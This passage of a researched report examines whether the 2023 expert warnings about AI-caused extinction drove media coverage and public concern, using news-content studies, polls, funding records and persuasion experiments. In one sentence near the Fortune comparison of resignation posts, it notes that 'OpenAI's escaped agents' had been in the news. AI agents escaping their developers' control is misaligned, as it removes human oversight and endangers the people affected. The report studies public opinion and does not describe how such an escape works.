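*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) is the most detailed study of the months around the warnings. It covers 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, CNN, Fox News and the *Times of India*. The articles were published in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. Software labelled each of the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI by the kind of situation it described, such as a statement, a risk or a warning. Two people also read 400 of the danger-related sentences, half from each period.

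| Measure | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Articles mentioning AI, per month | 132 | 842 |
| Share of those articles with danger-related language | 37.7% | 44.8% |
| Danger-related sentences in which AI is the source of danger (two readers) | 35% and 31% | 64% and 67.5% |
| Danger-related sentences with a broad or unspecified threat from AI (two readers) | 13% and 16% | 28% and 30.5% |

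"Warning" language grew the most, to about three times its earlier share. Sentences about people making statements, and about leaders and executives, also became more common, which Ryazanov and colleagues interpret as a larger role for experts and powerful people. We would expect these changes if expert warnings made extinction a public subject.

But roughly four-fifths of the increase in articles with danger-related language came from the growth in AI coverage overall. The figures imply about 50 such articles a month before ChatGPT and about 377 after. If their share of AI coverage had stayed at 37.7%, there would still have been about 317. Ryazanov and colleagues describe a tenfold rise in coverage, but their monthly averages show a rise of about 6.4 times. The true growth may have been smaller, because they found the articles through Google, which may favour recent ones.

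The dangers were often mundane. Ryazanov and colleagues attribute the change in tone largely to stories about particular abuses, such as fraud and cheating in exams, and secondarily to unspecified threats. The second group presumably includes extinction, along with much general unease.

The study's dates also limit what it can show about the warnings. It divides the year at ChatGPT's release, so it groups a January article expressing alarm with a May article about Hinton. Its data end on 31 May 2023, one day after the extinction statement.

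Search data also point to ChatGPT. Ryazanov and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI" and "ChatGPT" between October 2021 and October 2023 surged immediately after ChatGPT's release, about four months before the pause letter reached the press. They describe the new level as several orders of magnitude higher than a year earlier. Google Trends can't really support that claim, since it scales searches from 0 to 100, but the timing is clear enough. The data don't show how many people were looking up extinction, and some who searched for "AI" may have wanted help with tasks such as homework.

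The best source on the share of coverage devoted to extinction is *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025). They searched for English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 and kept those from national news outlets with a known political leaning. This left about 163,000 articles, but they could read only about 43,000, from 27 countries, because of paywalls and dead links. A language model, GPT-4o, picked out the articles that described effects of AI and summarised the negative effects. It found 47,731 separate harms in 16,312 articles.

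*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) covers 12,385 articles on AI risks from 105 outlets in six countries. It found that socioeconomic and environmental risks got the most coverage. Job loss would normally count as a socioeconomic risk. Across all the countries, existential risks came fifth of six categories, ahead of only environmental ones. They accounted for 6.7% of the harms in North American coverage and 9.0% in European coverage. Societal risks, a much broader category, made up 50.9% in North America.

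Extinction made up only one harm in fifteen in these results, which is hard to reconcile with the complaint that it crowded out everything else. Abundance Institute's *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* claims that existential risk "gets most of the attention". Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* describes media "flooded with doomsday scenarios" and cites *Time*'s memorable June 2023 cover, "The End of Humanity", on which the letters A and I stood out in the last word.

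The critics have a partial answer, because an average over 34 months would hide a few weeks in the early summer of 2023 when extinction may have dominated the news. The keywords behind *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* include "driverless car" and "facial recognition", and articles about those rarely discuss extinction, so such a broad search will tend to find a low share. Neither study gives a magazine cover more weight than a paragraph on an inside page. Still, the expert-warning view requires only that the subject became familiar to everyone, which can happen even if it takes up a small part of the news.

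General attention to AI's risks lasted beyond 2023. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) found that articles related to AI risk rose from 0.31% of the *Wall Street Journal*'s output in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, with the sharpest increase after 2022. These figures cover every kind of AI risk, including risks to investors.

### Sweden as a counterexample

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) found in *Setting the AI Agenda* that warnings about distant or existential dangers remained a minority interest in Sweden, even though the country seemed a good place for them to take hold. Tegmark is Swedish and sometimes appears in the national media as an expert. They searched the opinion pages of Swedish newspapers from January 2000 to 25 October 2023, found 318 pieces that mentioned AI, and kept the 74 that were really about it. Three Swedish-speaking academics then classified each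 piece by whether its main argument concerned a short-term risk, a long-term risk or no risk.

In Bruinsma and colleagues' Swedish sample, 11 pieces were about long-term risk, 31 were about short-term risk and 32 were about neither. Both kinds of warning became more frequent after ChatGPT's release, but short-term warnings increased much faster. Bruinsma and colleagues write that much media attention turned to extinction after the pause letter, though that wasn't the main change in their sample.

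The authorship of the pieces fits the expert-warning view better. Academics wrote eight of the 11 long-term pieces, and people from industry helped write the other three. None of the 14 pieces by politicians in the sample was about long-term risk. So experts did introduce the subject, but Swedish politicians did not take it up, and Sweden had no second story like the one Sunak provided in Britain.

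The experts who wrote about long-term risk were also few. A single mathematician wrote all four of the long-term pieces by mathematicians, and none of the 15 entries for computer scientists was about long-term risk. With numbers this small, one prolific professor could change the result, and opinion pages aren't the same as news coverage. But the Swedish sample is a useful check on the impression, easily gained from British and American headlines, that AI experts everywhere were warning about extinction in 2023.

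### Whether the warnings changed opinion

In a British government survey in August 2023, a third of adults chose loss of control as one of AI's greatest risks, and the government suggested that the warnings had affected the results. Its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation described the recognition of existential risks as "likely reflecting the increased visibility of this narrative" in the preceding months. YouGov similarly called the rise it found in June "no surprise" given the headlines.

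These are informed guesses, and neither organisation tested them. The government survey does have some suggestive evidence on a related subject, data security. Among people who recalled a recent news story about the use of data, the most common topic was data breaches and leaks, at 36%. Two large breaches, at the Electoral Commission and the Police Service of Northern Ireland, made the news while the interviews were under way. Insecure storage that leads to hacking or theft was also the most commonly chosen risk of data use, at 57%. This suggests that the news shaped people's worries, but people who already feared hackers may have remembered those stories better.

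Research on other subjects makes the guess more plausible. Bruinsma and colleagues draw on agenda-setting theory, which goes back to a 1972 paper by Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw. The theory holds that the news influences which subjects people think about more than what they think of them. A later Swedish study, also cited by Bruinsma and colleagues, found that the public came to see issues as more important after the traditional media covered them heavily. If the same is true of AI, the warnings should have increased attention to extinction more than fear of it.

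The timing of the polls supports the expert-warning view less than one might expect. The table lists the poll questions repeated in 2023 alongside the warnings that came between each pair of polling dates.

| Question | Dates | Warnings in between | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britons who chose AI as a likely cause of extinction | February 2022 to June 2023 | All those up to the extinction statement | 7% to 17% |
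| Americans who named AI as a likely cause of extinction, unprompted | December 2022 to April 2023 | Pause letter, *Time* article | 7% to 12% |
| The same question | April 2023 to April 2024 | Hinton, Altman, extinction statement, Bletchley Park | 12% to 15% |
| Americans concerned that AI could end the human race | April to November 2023 | Hinton, Altman, extinction statement | 46% to 43% |

In the United States, these figures barely changed during the months with the clearest warnings about extinction. The three-point rise from April 2023 to April 2024 could be noise, and concern on the other question fell slightly. The earlier American rise came at about the time of the pause letter, which mentioned jobs as well as control and was not signed by the heads of the three leading companies. If a warning caused that rise, it was the pause letter, which lacked the features that supposedly made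 the extinction statement so effective.

Defenders can reply that the April polls came at a peak of public attention, and that concern would have faded sooner if Hinton and the others had kept quiet. These polls don't rule that out. The defenders' best evidence is the British rise, which was larger and came in the country whose government took up the subject most eagerly. But the British polls were 15 months apart, and ChatGPT also came out during that time.

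Coverage and public concern rose together, but that does not show that one caused the other. ChatGPT could have driven both. It also helped to cause the warnings, since the pause letter responded to the speed of progress and called for a halt to anything more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. Public concern may also have increased coverage, because editors publish more about a subject when readers are already anxious about it. And Monmouth University had recorded its 11-point rise by January 2023, before any of these warnings appeared.

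A weekly count of stories that mention extinction would show whether coverage jumped after each warning or was already climbing, which studies that count articles by the year or half-year can't show. The most useful evidence on opinion would come from asking comparable samples the same question in the last week of May 2023 and the second week of June, because ChatGPT was available both times and the extinction statement came out in between.

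## Other explanations: using chatbots, organised campaigns and company interests

When experts issued their warnings in 2023, millions of people were trying ChatGPT for the first time. Nonprofits with wealthy donors had organised the two best-known warnings, and some of the signatories ran companies that sold AI. Each of these facts suggests another explanation for why extinction became a public subject. People may have been reacting to the chatbots, campaigners may have drawn public attention to extinction, or companies may have encouraged a fear that was good for business.

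### Seeing what chatbots could do

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and a more capable model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. People who had watched a program write a passable essay in seconds may not have needed an expert to explain why machines might one day outthink them. If so, using chatbots had already partly persuaded the public when experts spoke about the danger.

Americans became more confident in what AI can do between 2021 and 2023, according to a survey that two Stony Brook University researchers ran in both years, described in the university's *What Does the American Public Really Think of AI?* (2024). In April 2023, about two-thirds of weekly users thought existing AI tools could become sentient, compared with just over a third of people who had never used one, according to Morning Consult's *Most of the Public Believes Artificial Intelligence Tools Can Achieve Singularity*.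 Seven in ten regular users were concerned that AI tools posed an existential threat, compared with just over six in ten of all adults. Morning Consult concluded that "more interaction with AI leads to more concern", and suggested that users had seen chatbots make things up or claim to be human.

YouGov found a wider gap that same month. Among Americans who used AI tools somewhat or very often, 63% were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 37% of those who never used them. If the sample of 1,000 included 200 frequent users and 500 people who never used AI, the margin of error for this 26-point gap would be about eight points, so chance would be very unlikely to explain it.

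Age could explain part of the gap. Among adults under 30, 60% were concerned, against 30% of those aged 65 and over, and young people presumably used AI more. A rough calculation with invented age shares shows the possible effect. It assumes that 40% of frequent users were under 30 and 5% were 65 or over, while 15% of people who never used AI were under 30 and 30% were 65 or over. If about 47% of people aged 30 to 64 were concerned and use itself made no difference, 51% of frequent users and 44% of non-users would have been concerned. This suggests that age would account for perhaps seven of the 26 points.

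Other differences between the groups are harder to rule out. People who find AI fascinating are likely both to try it and to read about its dangers. Frequent users were also much less likely than other people to answer "not sure" about a pause in AI development. Someone who moves from "not sure" to an opinion can add to the share who are concerned without having become more afraid. But users weren't simply more anxious about everything, since they were about as concerned about nuclear weapons as people who never used AI (70% and 69%).

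In Monmouth University's poll of January 2023, worry that AI might threaten humanity's existence was about as common among people who had heard a lot about recent developments as among those who had heard little or nothing. It was more common among older people, at 61% of those aged 55 and over and 46% of those under 35, the opposite of YouGov's pattern. After allowing for weighting, that 15-point gap is about the size of its margin of error, so it may not be real. Hearing about AI isn't the same as using it, but the results still give some reason to doubt that contact with the new chatbots was what frightened people, because the young and the well informed would probably have shown that fear first.

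Chatbot use alone can't explain the change in opinion, because too few people had used ChatGPT. infoDOCKET's *Pew Research* (2023) cites a survey from March 2023 in which 58% of American adults had heard of ChatGPT and only 14% had used it. In Marist Poll's *Artificial Intelligence & ChatGPT*, from the same month, 62% said they had heard little or nothing about it. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose by 14 points, from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023. If ChatGPT users had started with the same views as everyone else, 38% of them were already more concerned than excited. A change of mind by all the other users would have raised the national figure by only about nine points. More people tried ChatGPT between March and August, but it isn't plausible that nearly all of them came away alarmed.

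A broader version of the explanation avoids this problem. People could be impressed by ChatGPT without using it, because they could read its answers in the newspaper or hear about a relative using it for homework. But this version is hard to separate from the effect of news coverage, which also carried the experts' warnings.

Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* breaks down the 14-point rise by how much people had heard about AI.

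| Heard about AI | More concerned than excited, December 2022 | More concerned than excited, August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| A lot | 31% | 47% |
| A little | 39% | 58% |

The share who had heard a lot grew by seven points, but that can't have produced the rise in concern, because this group was the less concerned one at both dates. If people's views had depended only on how much they had heard, the shift would have lowered national concern by about half a point. The rise came from growing concern within the groups. People were probably hearing more alarming things, or had begun to take what they heard more seriously.

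The rise was also no smaller among older people, who were probably the least likely to use chatbots. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the share who were more concerned than excited in each age group:

| Age | December 2022 | Summer 2023 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 29% | 42% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 43% | 59% | 47% |
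| 65 and over | 45% | 61% | 59% |
| All adults | 38% | 52% | 52% |

If using chatbots made people worried, national concern should have kept growing after 2023 as more people used them. Pew Research Center reports that use did grow, but national concern was the same in June 2026 as in 2023. Concern rose 13 points among adults under 30 and fell 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. Most adults under 30 say they use chatbots, so their growing concern fits the explanation better. But it may have had little to do with extinction. The share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026.

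### Who paid for the campaigns

Another explanation is that a small, well-funded movement put extinction on the agenda. Politico made this argument most fully in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published in October 2023. The article centres on Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy is close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how people can do the most good with their money and careers. Many effective altruists think that reducing the risk of extinction from AI is one of the best ways to do so.

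The table shows who funded some of the organisations behind the letters, polls and policy fellowships of 2023. Its sources are Politico's article, Matsakis's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (2023) and the organisations' own records.

| Organisation | What it did in 2023 | Known funding |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Pause letter | An endowment from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum |
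| Center for AI Safety | Extinction statement | About $11 million from Open Philanthropy in three grants |
| Rethink Priorities | Polls in April and June | $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022 to study AI governance |
| AI Policy Institute (AIPI) | Polls from July | Anonymous donors in technology and finance |
| Horizon Institute for Public Service | Placed AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks | Nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022 |

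The Center for AI Safety received about $9.2 million in grants in the seven months before it published the extinction statement. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* records $5.16 million in November 2022, and Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* records another $4.03 million in April 2023. The timing suggests a possible link, but both grants were for general support, so they don't show that Open Philanthropy paid for the statement or knew of it in advance. In October 2023 Open Philanthropy added a final grant of $1.87 million and listed advocacy among the center's activities.

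The Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, had a different main funder. By 2023 it relied mainly on Buterin's 2021 gift of cryptocurrency, which InfluenceWatch, a website run by a conservative research group, values at $665.8 million. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, had paid for the institute's first programme of research grants, according to Future of Life Institute's *Finances*. The institute says Buterin has no role in its decisions and that it takes no money from large technology companies. One donor, the programmer Jaan Tallinn, does influence its positions, because he sits on its board. Matsakis reports that Open Philanthropy had also given it some money, though the institute denies any affiliation with effective altruism.

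Politico focused mainly on influence over lawmakers. Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows through Horizon, a nonprofit it had effectively created. Three senators who led the Senate's work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A Horizon fellow in Senator Blumenthal's office had come straight from OpenAI. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had helped write the White House's proposed AI Bill of Rights, feared that talk of catastrophe would use up the little attention Congress gives to technology. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought such talk would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and loss of privacy.

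The organisations replied that none of this was improper. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that the programme did not pursue particular policies or choose fellows for their beliefs about long-term risks. He and Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, pointed out that other groups, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for congressional fellows. Groups with other priorities, including the American Civil Liberties Union and Public Citizen, also organised, holding a briefing on Capitol Hill about AI and civil rights in September 2023. The Future of Life Institute openly describes its mission as advocacy in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*.

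Arguing openly for a view and raising money to do so is ordinary politics, and the reply is convincing as far as the letters are concerned. Both had named organisers and public lists of signatories. Fortune (2023) called Open Philanthropy's influence covert, which is too strong for an organisation that published its grants on its website. The complaint has more force where people did keep things quiet. AIPI didn't name its early donors. A researcher at the think tank RAND, which had just received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy to study risks from AI, sent congressional staff a plan for licensing AI developers. He asked recipients of a later email to keep it off the public internet. (RAND said that the plan was not final and that donors don't influence its findings.)

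None of this shows that money changed what the public believed. Most of the grants that Politico traced paid for research and policy staff, whose audience was a few hundred people in Washington. In 2024, the year after the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute spent less than $2 million on media and outreach, about 11% of its $17 million in spending. The campaign also began years before the public took notice. The institute dates from 2014, and by the time a Georgetown University think tank on technology opened in 2019, Open Philanthropy had given it $55 million. Yet even in early 2022, few Britons chose AI as a likely cause of extinction.

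The funding also didn't reliably produce alarming polls. Rethink Priorities received money from Open Philanthropy, but it reported that few Americans considered AI the most likely cause of extinction and that most people didn't worry about AI much in their daily lives. AIPI, which had different donors, published much more alarming figures.

Campaigning is better seen as part of the expert-warning explanation than as a rival to it, because someone had to write the sentence that hundreds of researchers signed on the same day and ask them to sign it. Fast Company Middle East combines the campaigning and chatbot explanations, arguing that ChatGPT made rapid progress in AI "palpable" and that the resulting anxiety gave effective altruists an opening to convince the world of the risk. This combination fits the long delay between the first grants and the first sign of public interest better than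 either explanation does alone.

### The argument that fear sells AI

The companies could also gain from the alarm. Brian Merchant, a technology columnist, argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Afraid of AI?* (2023) that the companies selling AI wanted the public to fear it, because a product that might transform or destroy the world sounds worth buying. The column appeared on 31 March, two days after the press took up the pause letter. Merchant repeated the argument in April in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Is OpenAI Cultivating Fear to Sell AI?*.

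Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, made this argument more fully in Undark after the extinction statement. He argued that companies could gain from talking about a hypothetical catastrophe because it costs them much less than fixing the bias, surveillance and job losses that AI already causes. Such talk also presents AI to customers and governments as enormously powerful, so that they fear being left behind. "Doomsaying is great marketing," he wrote. He added that he knew many of the signatories and thought most of them were sincere.

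Other critics focused on regulation. TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* argues that alarmed politicians will propose strict rules that large companies with legal departments can afford to follow but start-ups can't. Garry Tan, the head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, told TheWrap that those raising the alarm might be unintentionally helping big technology firms. Raji made a similar objection to the licences for advanced AI that Altman had asked Congress to introduce. Levine replied that rules for the most advanced models would mainly burden companies like OpenAI and Anthropic and leave smaller developers alone.

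Some critics dismissed the warnings without accusing the companies of self-interest. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, thought the idea of extinction was spreading like a ghost story and that there was no more evidence for it than in 1950, according to an article reposted by Low (2023). Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* blamed the news media, including prestigious newspapers, for spreading panic.

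Some of the arguments about company interest conflict. Executives who want to advertise need only attention. Those who want to distract governments from present harms need the rules on extinction to be weak or absent, while those who want to keep out competitors need strict rules. The same company could hardly pursue the last two aims at once, so evidence for one tends to count against the other. Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed binding safety rules on advanced AI. This weakens the claim that big companies wanted strict rules, although a company may oppose one state's bill and still prefer a federal licence. Their opposition is consistent with Calo's expectation that the companies would offer little more than white papers and workshops.

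The main reply to this argument is that most companies with the same interest said the opposite. In a survey of technology executives' statements from late 2024, The Obsolete Newsletter found that Musk was the only current head of a very large technology company who had said explicitly that AI might end humanity. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon had called it overhyped. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia probably gained more from the AI boom than any other, compared AI to a microwave oven. According to a book that the newsletter cites, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg feared they would turn lawmakers against companies like Facebook.

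These companies sold many other things, so a fairer comparison for OpenAI is Cohere, which also depended on selling AI models. *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction 'absurd'* (Mollman, 2023) reported that Aidan Gomez, who ran the company, called such debates an "absurd use of our time" in June 2023. Microsoft is an even better test, because its leaders shared the same commercial interest. Its chief technology officer and chief scientific officer both signed the extinction statement, while its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he was not at all worried about human-level AI arriving soon. Company interest could still explain these cases if Cohere was small enough to fear regulation and Microsoft was hedging its bets, but an explanation that fits both signing and refusing to sign doesn't help us predict who will do which.

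Many signatories also had no product to sell. Yoshua Bengio had stayed at his university while colleagues joined large technology companies, and Geoffrey Hinton had left Google. Academics can gain funding and fame when their field seems important, as Calo suggested, but this applies to any scientist who warns the public.

Altman is the critics' strongest example. He talked frankly about extinction before OpenAI had a product, when it needed money and talent, and played it down as the company grew more successful. In November 2023 he said he didn't think we were all going to go extinct, and an essay he published in September 2024 about the future of AI didn't mention extinction. A reader of the newsletter's article pointed out that this is how he would have behaved if he had used the fear to raise money and dropped it once safety became expensive. He could also have behaved this way because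 his views changed as he watched the technology develop. His statements alone don't show which explanation is right, though the newsletter's author thinks he was probably sincere in 2015.

Even if company interest explains why executives gave warnings, as the critics say, it doesn't explain why people believed them. An insincere warning can frighten people as much as a sincere one, so to explain public opinion, the critics would have to show that it moved when the executives spoke.

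### What the timing of the polls can test

The four explanations predict increases in fear at different times.

| Explanation | When fear should have risen |
|---|---|
| Expert warnings | From the end of March 2023, with further rises after Hinton's departure from Google and the extinction statement |
| Seeing or using chatbots | From December 2022, with a further rise after GPT-4 in mid-March |
| Organised campaigns | After the letters, which were the campaigners' main appeals to the public |
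| Company interest | When executives spoke most prominently, in the second half of May |

The rise Monmouth found by January 2023 came too early for the letters or the executives to have caused it. Chatbots are a possible cause, since 60% of Monmouth's respondents had heard of products like ChatGPT, but much of the rise since 2015 may have come before ChatGPT existed. The share of Americans who had heard a lot about recent developments in AI also grew over those years, from 12% to 35%. This alone can't explain the rise, because people who had heard a lot were no more worried than anyone else.

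ChatGPT's launch doesn't seem to have alarmed people much, at least not at once. Pew Research Center surveyed people from 12 to 18 December 2022, about two weeks after the release. Concern stood at 38%, compared with 37% in November 2021, when the question included a short explanation of AI. It rose 14 points over the next eight months, a period that included GPT-4's release, both letters and Hinton's departure.

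Rethink Priorities ran more closely spaced polls in that period, asking Americans in April and June 2023 how much they worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects on themselves and on society. The June poll ran on the 2nd and 3rd, days after the extinction statement.

| Answer | April 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 27% | 24% |
| A fair amount | 21% | 24% |
| A fair amount or more | 28% | 32% |

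With about 2,400 respondents each time, the simple margin of error for the four-point change in the last row is 2.6 points. The real uncertainty is greater because the respondents were volunteers and the figures come from a statistical model. Rethink Priorities also compared all the answers together, and estimated that a randomly chosen person in June would be more worried than one in April 52% of the time, counting ties as half. No change would give 50%. It concluded that any increase was small and might be negligible.

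Worry thus barely rose between mid-April and early June, although Hinton left Google, Altman testified to the Senate and the heads of three leading AI companies signed the extinction statement in those weeks. This counts against the idea that the expert warnings of May frightened the public. It counts even more against the company-interest explanation, because the executives were at their most prominent then. If Pew's and Rethink Priorities' questions measure roughly the same thing, most of the 14-point rise must have come before mid-April or after early June.

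The earlier period seems more likely, since it included GPT-4, the pause letter and the rapid spread of ChatGPT. The share of Americans who named AI unprompted as a likely cause of extinction also rose between December and April. However, the press began covering the pause letter only 15 days after GPT-4 came out, and no repeated poll was taken between the two. GPT-4 was at first available mainly to paying subscribers, so most people would have learned about it from the news, as they did with the letter.

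This test has an important limit because Pew and Rethink Priorities both measured general worry about AI, not fear of extinction. In the April poll, worry was linked less closely to expecting extinction than to expecting AI to do more harm than good. Rethink Priorities suggested that people may find job loss and similar harms easier to imagine, and so worry about them more from day to day. Someone who accepted the extinction statement but went back to worrying about everyday problems would not have changed their answer. The June poll may also have been too early to record the statement's effect on people who heard of it later, through friends or politicians' reactions.

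In September, Fortune (2026) compared the audiences for three posts by people leaving AI companies. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, which said that safety had taken second place to products, got 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 got about a million in two days. Jacob Coxon's post in 2026 passed 100 million within days, although Fortune considered it nearly identical to Leike's. View counts are a crude measure, especially over different lengths of time, and none of the three was as eminent as Hinton. But if similar warnings can reach audiences of such different sizes, the state of the audience must matter too. By the time Coxon's post appeared, OpenAI's escaped agents had also been in the news.

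## Experiments on whether extinction warnings change minds or displace concern about jobs

Experiments provide evidence on two disputed questions about 2023: whether warnings about extinction make people more concerned about it, and whether they draw concern away from harms such as job loss. Because researchers decide who sees a warning, an experiment can separate its effect from that of other events, which polls taken before and after the warning can't do.

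### Before and after a warning

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory showed each of 350 Americans one of seven news items about the dangers of AI, with 50 people per item. Participants answered the Observatory's open question about causes of extinction before and after reading or watching the item. The Observatory counted a person's awareness as higher if, roughly, they added AI to their three causes or ranked it higher. Participants also estimated the chance of extinction and rated their concern from 0 to 10. A dash in the table means there is no figure.

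| News item | Showed higher awareness | Rise in average estimate | Rise in average concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Economist*, on stopping AI "going rogue" | 52% | about 8 points | 1.5 |
| CNN, interview with Stuart Russell | 48% | 9 points | 1.5 |
| CNBC, interview with Gary Marcus | 48% | 9 points | 1.3 |
| *Time*, article by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 points | 1.3 |
| *Time*, article by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy | – | about 4 points | 1.3 |
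| Fox News, article on Geoffrey Hinton | about 30% | about 4 points | 0.9 |
| Fox News, video on the White House's response | about 30% | about 8 points | 0.7 |

The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets are more persuasive. More than 80% of participants who saw an item from *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN or *Time* had some trust in that outlet, compared with 55% to 62% for Fox News. But only 50 people saw each item, so the 22-point gap between the highest and lowest awareness figures only just exceeds its margin of error of about 19 points. The items also differed in content, for example between a video about how the White House responded to a worry and an expert's explanation of the worry.

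These figures almost certainly overstate lasting change. People who name AI as a threat to humanity minutes after reading an article that says so may only be remembering the article. Some participants will also guess which answer the researchers hope for and give it to be helpful. The Observatory did not question people again weeks later, and it acknowledges that it measured only short-term effects.

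The test also had no comparison group, so there is no way to know how much of the rise in awareness the article about AI caused. Some people may show higher awareness only because they think harder when they meet the question a second time. If 45% of people who read about AI showed higher awareness, and so did 10% of people who read about gardening, the article about AI would account for only 35 of the 45 points.

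An older test of essays about AI risk found a smaller change. Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016) reported that readers' concern rose by an average of 0.5 points on a scale from 1 to 10.

### An audience at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 about 180 people came to a Harvard book event to hear Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then asked him questions and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, compares the anonymous answers of the 89 people who completed the same survey before and after the event.

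Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89, 29 chose a higher range afterwards, six chose a lower one and 54 didn't change. The change depended on how much people already knew about the arguments:

| Had heard or read about the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
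|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One more person had heard nothing at all before.)

If this pattern holds more widely, a warning has most of its effect the first time someone hears it. That would help explain why concern in the United States barely changed after the later warnings of 2023, since many people had already heard the idea by then. But the evidence for this pattern comes from small groups, and the two experts who lowered their estimates are too few to show anything.

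The audience was also very unlike the public. They had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, and their median estimate was about 50% before Soares spoke. AI researchers who were asked a similar question in a 2023 survey gave a median answer of 5%. Another 40 people completed the first survey but not the second, and if the unpersuaded were more likely to skip it, the measured rise is too large. As in the Observatory's tests, there was no comparison group or later follow-up.

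The survey also asked whether respondents agreed with the extinction statement of May 2023. Agreement rose only from 93% to 96%, because almost everyone already agreed, but the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%.

### Arguments on paper, and one about music

The effects are smaller when researchers include a comparison. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four small polls of about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the main poll. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would drive humanity extinct or substantially disempower it, read one of eleven short arguments, and then estimated the chance again.

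In the main poll, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The five-point difference between those who raised it and those who lowered it has a margin of error of 5.2 points, so even its direction is uncertain. The average estimate rose by about 1.3%.

One of the eleven arguments was a control, consisting only of the claim that AI might contribute substantially to making music. AI Impacts introduced it, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity. It was the third worst at raising estimates, but participants rated it the third most compelling, and overall its results were similar to those of the real arguments. Some of the change in this poll, and presumably in the Observatory's, therefore comes from answering the same question twice.

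Counterarguments mattered more than the arguments. In the first, smaller poll, AI Impacts listed objections under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 did not change them. After it removed the objections, estimates rose overall. News stories about the 2023 warnings often quoted critics, so a typical reader may have been less alarmed than someone who read the warning alone.

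The argument from expert opinion did worst of all, perhaps because participants listened to experts who were less alarmed than they were. A reader of the article suggested this explanation, noting that the argument used 5% as an example of the probability that experts assign to extinction, while the median participant had started at 11%. A typical participant who deferred to the experts would have lowered their estimate, so the result may not count against the view that expert warnings moved the public.

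AI Impacts calls the work "small and scrappy" and did not check it carefully for errors. It also found that people gave lower estimates when they chose from buttons than when they typed a number or used a slider, and these differences were much larger than a 1.3% rise.

### The argument that extinction is a distraction

Many critics of the 2023 extinction warnings feared that they would draw public attention away from bias, surveillance, exploitation and lost jobs. This could happen if people have only so much attention for AI.

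Critics raised this objection to the pause letter within days, and some of them were people whose research it had cited. The letter's references included "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a well-known paper on the risks of large language models. Margaret Mitchell, one of the paper's authors, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". All the listed authors then responded jointly in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, arguing that AI's harms are already here and come from the people and corporations that deploy automated systems. They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. After Hinton's warnings in May, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, similarly urged people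 to focus on today's problems and to recognise when science fiction is "dressed up as science".

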